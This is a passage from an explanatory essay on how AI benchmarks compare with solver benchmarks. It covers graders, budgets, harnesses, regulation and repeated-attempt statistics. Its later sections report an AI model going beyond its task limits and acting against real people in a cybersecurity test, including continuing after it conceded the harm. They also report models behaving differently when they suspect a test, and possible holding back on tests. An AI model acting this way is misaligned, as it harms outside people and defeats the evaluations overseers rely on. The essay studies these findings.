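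That last possibility is a real concern for people who test safety. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that companies' terms of service discourage independent research, because testing whether a model will help with something harmful can look exactly like misuse, and researchers may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. They call on companies to promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. Running mathematics questions is unlikely to cause trouble, but tests of cybersecurity or biology could easily set off a company's filters. The safeguards on Fable 5 also kept several organisations from evaluating it fully, even without an explicit ban.

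Developers also restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. This can affect a rival that wants to do more than measure a model's performance, but it isn't a DeWitt clause. Amazon's cloud business has for years had a term that might suit both solver and AI benchmarking. It lets customers publish comparisons involving Amazon's services if they include everything needed to repeat the test. In exchange, Amazon may test the customers' own products and publish those results.

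Testing a model before its release requires the company's permission. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary on Fable 5.1, much as Gurobi reviews academic comparisons, although Gurobi promises to review only the method. A tester that publishes something the company dislikes might not get access to the next model, and readers couldn't tell if the tester had left out a criticism.

Money is a bigger obstacle for AI testers than for Mittelmann, who needed computers and time but got the solvers free. A single run of a large benchmark can cost more than $10,000 with a frontier model, and most of that goes to the company being tested. Developers can remove this expense by giving testers free credits, but the testers then depend on them. Commercial testers may instead sell their services to the companies they rank. None of these arrangements makes a result wrong, but readers should be able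 to see which one applies.

### The new legal duties

Several laws now require AI developers to publish information about their models or let outsiders examine them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework. For each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

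From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois goes further on outside checks, with a law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

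The federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled. Since the agreement is voluntary, a company that dislikes an audit could leave, as IBM and FICO left Mittelmann's benchmarks.

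None of these measures requires a developer to have its ordinary capability scores checked. They can cover a score that is evidence about a serious danger. For example, a company could violate SB 53 if it misreported how well its model helps with biological weapons. The measures would not normally cover a misleading coding score in a launch post, and an auditor who examines safety procedures has no obvious reason to rerun a mathematics benchmark.

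A developer wants its model to look as capable as possible in advertising, but may want it to look less capable in an assessment of catastrophic risk, because a high score can trigger expensive precautions. Auditors of safety reports will therefore mainly have to look for tests in which the developer didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, whereas the best-of-27 problem makes a model look too capable.

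General advertising law comes closer to covering ordinary scores. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. The order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A plainly false score for a frontier model could presumably lead to a similar case. But if a developer runs many tests honestly and advertises only the best results, the published numbers are all true, and it would be much harder to prove that customers were deceived.

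## Where does the comparison between solvers and AI models break down?

Even if AI companies published every result, AI testers would still lack some advantages that solver testers have. A computer can check a solver's plan, and testers can rerun an old version of a solver years later. Several of the practices in the earlier sections depend on such advantages.

### Graders that make mistakes

MIPLIB's solution checker tests a plan against the original instance, so people rarely argue about whether the plan is valid. A few AI benchmarks come close. FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A program then confirms that the submission proves exactly the right statement and uses only permitted axioms (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

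The certainty of a Lean proof makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model could therefore find a proof but fail the test because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

Lean can't check a research report or a business plan, so a person or another model has to grade it, usually against a list of requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 such requirements. Each accuracy figure in the table is the average of the share of met requirements that the grader marked as met and the share of unmet ones that it marked as unmet.

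| | Research reports | Coding agents' work |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Average length of the graded work | 7,100 tokens | 49,400 tokens |

The best models were about as accurate as people, so hiring human graders wouldn't solve the problem. Two groups of annotators labelled everything independently and agreed on 90.4% of the requirements. The official answers came from settling their disagreements, so the human accuracy figures may be slightly too high.

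Grading errors at this rate can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a grader is right 89.4% of the time, whether or not a requirement is met. A model that meets 80% of the requirements would score 0.8 × 89.4% + 0.2 × 10.6% = 73.6%, and one that meets 70% would score 65.8%. The true 10-point lead shrinks to 7.9 points. Repeated runs would make the scores more precise but would not correct this bias. The distortion is greater when a model must meet every requirement to pass. On a task with ten requirements, a flawless answer would pass only about a third of the time, assuming that the grader's errors are independent.

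Repeating the grading doesn't always reveal a grader's bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased grader would be near 50%. Testers can cancel most of this bias by grading each pair in both orders.

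Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement with people makes graders look better than they are. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons judged by experts, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. They also found that a grader's quality depends on the material. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better, it agreed with the official answer only 66% of the time, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.6.

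Finding the faults in an agent's work seems harder than checking one stated requirement. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests graders of research agents. The best overall scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report.

Automatic grading is only as accurate as the answer key or tests it uses. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro after finding that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed. So an AI tester can't treat the number of tasks passed as a hard fact, whereas a solver tester can treat the number of instances solved as one.

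### Models that disappear

Researchers can sometimes rerun a solver that is twenty years old, but they can lose access to an AI model while they are still writing their paper. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, omits Gemini 3 Pro from part of its analysis because Google had already deprecated the model.

A hosted model can also change while keeping its name, which is one possible reason Anthropic's Chartography score for Fable 5.1 rose between September and November. If a solver's result shifted like that, a tester could rerun the old program file to see whether the software caused the change. But a customer who repeats the Chartography test can't be sure that the same model, with the same safeguards, is answering.

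When an AI model is withdrawn, every practice that depends on running it again is weakened. Testers can't run the model on tasks that replace faulty ones, or repeat a baseline run that scored low by chance.

Publishing a solution can also make a problem less useful for testing AI models. MIPLIB publishes the best known answer to each instance and can still use the instance as a test, because solvers don't learn from published answers. But once a proof of an Erdős problem is public, it may end up in the training data of later models. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, less than three months after Epoch AI assembled the set. Epoch AI plans to compare later models on the problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. That comparison is fair, but the set will shrink, and the remaining problems will probably be the hardest.

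### Can the model do the task at all?

Some solver has finished every instance in MIPLIB's benchmark set, so the benchmark mainly measures how fast the other solvers are. Nobody knew whether any model could solve the Erdős problems. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. The remaining 338 of the 340 runs would count as timeouts in a solver benchmark. A solver that times out usually leaves a plan and a bound, which show how close it came, but an unfinished proof counts the same as no progress.

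Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. The table covers all of Epoch AI's attempts with this model.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
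| The others | 0 of 172 | – |

The model solved five problems instead of two, but the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the higher budget probably mattered more than the extra attempts. Epoch AI still gives the official score as 3%, because the later attempts didn't follow a fixed procedure.

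Budgets also matter on more ordinary benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity and on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. They warn that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what newer models can do. A dollar cap can also decide a ranking. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at low caps because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results when the cap was high enough.

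A model that reaches its token limit on a task might still have failed with more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the limit on about 81% of its failed tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Testers have to try several budgets to find out whether a larger one helps.

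The evidence conflicts on how much the harness affects an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which a change of harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, three models each used three harnesses on the same coding tasks, and the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that, across many benchmarks, scores vary about five times as much between models as between harnesses.

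These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the HAL figures compare a harness built for software tasks with a general-purpose one, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compares three coding harnesses. Harbor's statistical model also estimates one average effect for each harness, so a harness that helps one AI model and hurts another may appear to make no difference. Even in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one harness than with the other two. Kimi K3's scores hardly changed, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

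How much a ranking of models changes with the harness also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scores the similarity of rankings across harnesses, with higher values meaning more similar rankings, and reports 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. Running all models in one harness is the closest equivalent to Mittelmann's single test machine, but it may favour models that suit that harness. Comparing the models themselves therefore requires more than one harness.

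### Models that suspect a test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of its task and took actions against real people. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of forbidden action in 60% of runs. The later Anthropic models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

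The later models may behave better, but they are also better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. GPT-6 Astra attempted the most serious action in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had treated them as real. The two effects bias the evaluation in opposite directions, and a tester can't easily tell how large either is.

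Solver testers have no method for handling models that behave differently when they suspect a test. Neither secret tasks nor more runs help, because a model can recognise that a situation looks like a test without having seen the task before. The evidence is also limited because it comes from the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The problem is smaller for a mathematics benchmark because suspecting a test doesn't enable a model to produce a valid proof, although a low score could in principle mean that it held back.

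### Typical results and best results

Solver testers treat the best of several seeds as a distortion, but how testers should summarise several runs of an AI model depends on who needs the answer. A company buying a model to handle invoices wants to know how well it usually does, so the average over many runs is the right figure. A safety assessor may want to know whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, so a single success may matter more to the assessor than the average.

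If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The assessor would therefore consider it dangerous, even though a buyer would consider it useless for the task.

The calculation is valid only if every attempt has the same 2% chance of success. A model can also average 2% by always succeeding on a few tasks and never on the rest.

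| How a 2% average arises | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance on every task | 2% | 87% |
| 4% chance on half the tasks, none on the others | 2% | 49% |
| Certain success on 2% of tasks, none on the others | 2% | 2% |

Epoch AI's results on the Erdős problems resemble the last row more than the first. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 attempts on the others. An assessor who applied the formula to an average over different tasks could greatly overstate the danger, so the repeated attempts have to be on the same task.

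A small number of runs can also miss the danger. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no unsanctioned actions about 31% of the time. Even if a model fails a task 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would give an attacker with 100 attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate of 2%, a tester needs 149 straight failures, which would cost about $45,000 for a single task at $300 per attempt.

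Best-case and typical results should be reported separately. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, accepts best-of-several scores as upper bounds for managing risk, but argues against plotting them beside scores from single attempts with a fixed budget.

The solver community records best cases separately from its benchmarks. An instance comes off MIPLIB's list of open problems once anyone solves it, on any machine and after any number of failures. SCIP solved one open instance in two of 100 runs, which shows that the instance can be solved, even though SCIP is unreliable on it. Epoch AI likewise keeps separate lists of the problems solved in its official runs, in its other attempts and by outsiders.

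### Which program wins, and why

Some solver researchers have doubted whether contests are a good way to learn about algorithms. John Hooker's *Testing Heuristics* (1995) compared most experiments in the field to track meets. A contest shows which program is faster but not why, because each program contains all of its author's best ideas and differs from its rivals in many ways. Hooker considered comparisons with commercial programs almost worthless scientifically, because those programs also contain secret features.

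Hooker also argued that test sets and algorithms shape each other. Test problems often come from papers that introduced a new method, and those papers would not have appeared if the method had done badly on those problems. Later methods with different strengths then look poor on these problems. New methods also have to compete with programs that experts have improved for decades. Hooker cites a suggestion by other researchers that interior-point methods might have seemed too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a few years later, when simplex programs had become much faster.

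Hooker wanted controlled experiments instead of contests, and gave an example from programs that decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Like branch-and-bound solvers, these programs split a problem by fixing one variable at a time, and some rules for choosing the variable work much better than others. Hooker and a colleague tested two explanations for why: that good rules create subproblems that are likely to have a solution, and that good rules simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They derived predictions from each explanation and tested them in plain programs that were identical except for the rule. The results refuted the first explanation and agreed with the second. The study would have counted as a failure in a contest, because its programs were slower than the best published ones.

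Defenders of contests can point to how much solvers have improved. Gleixner and colleagues report that 134 instances in MIPLIB 2010 had no proven optimum at first, and that only 70 still lacked one by the end of 2018. The leading commercial solvers also became much faster over roughly the same period. Public rankings gave their developers targets and a reason to hurry. But customers also wanted faster solvers, and nobody knows how much progress there would have been without the rankings. Hooker himself called the DIMACS challenges, a series of contests, highly beneficial, partly because they encouraged more careful testing. He accepted benchmarks for finished products but objected to using them as the main method of research.

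His criticism applies even more strongly to AI models. Lodi and Tramontani could switch off zero-half cuts in CPLEX and measure the effect, but an outsider can't remove one part of Fable 5.2's training. When Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra, the cause could be more data, a larger model or better training, and the companies keep most of these details secret. A pass rate without an explanation is also a poor guide to how a model will perform on tasks that differ from those in the benchmark.

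Outsiders can still run controlled experiments on the things they can change, such as the harness, the budget and the information a model receives. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that Mythos 5 had lacked evidence that the people it was acting against were real. They restarted the task in a simulation and gradually added such evidence to the model's notes. After about four additions, the model usually answered, if asked directly, that continuing would harm real people and was outside its task. But when it resumed the task, it continued in every run they observed, even with 16 additions, so a lack of evidence can't have been the whole explanation.
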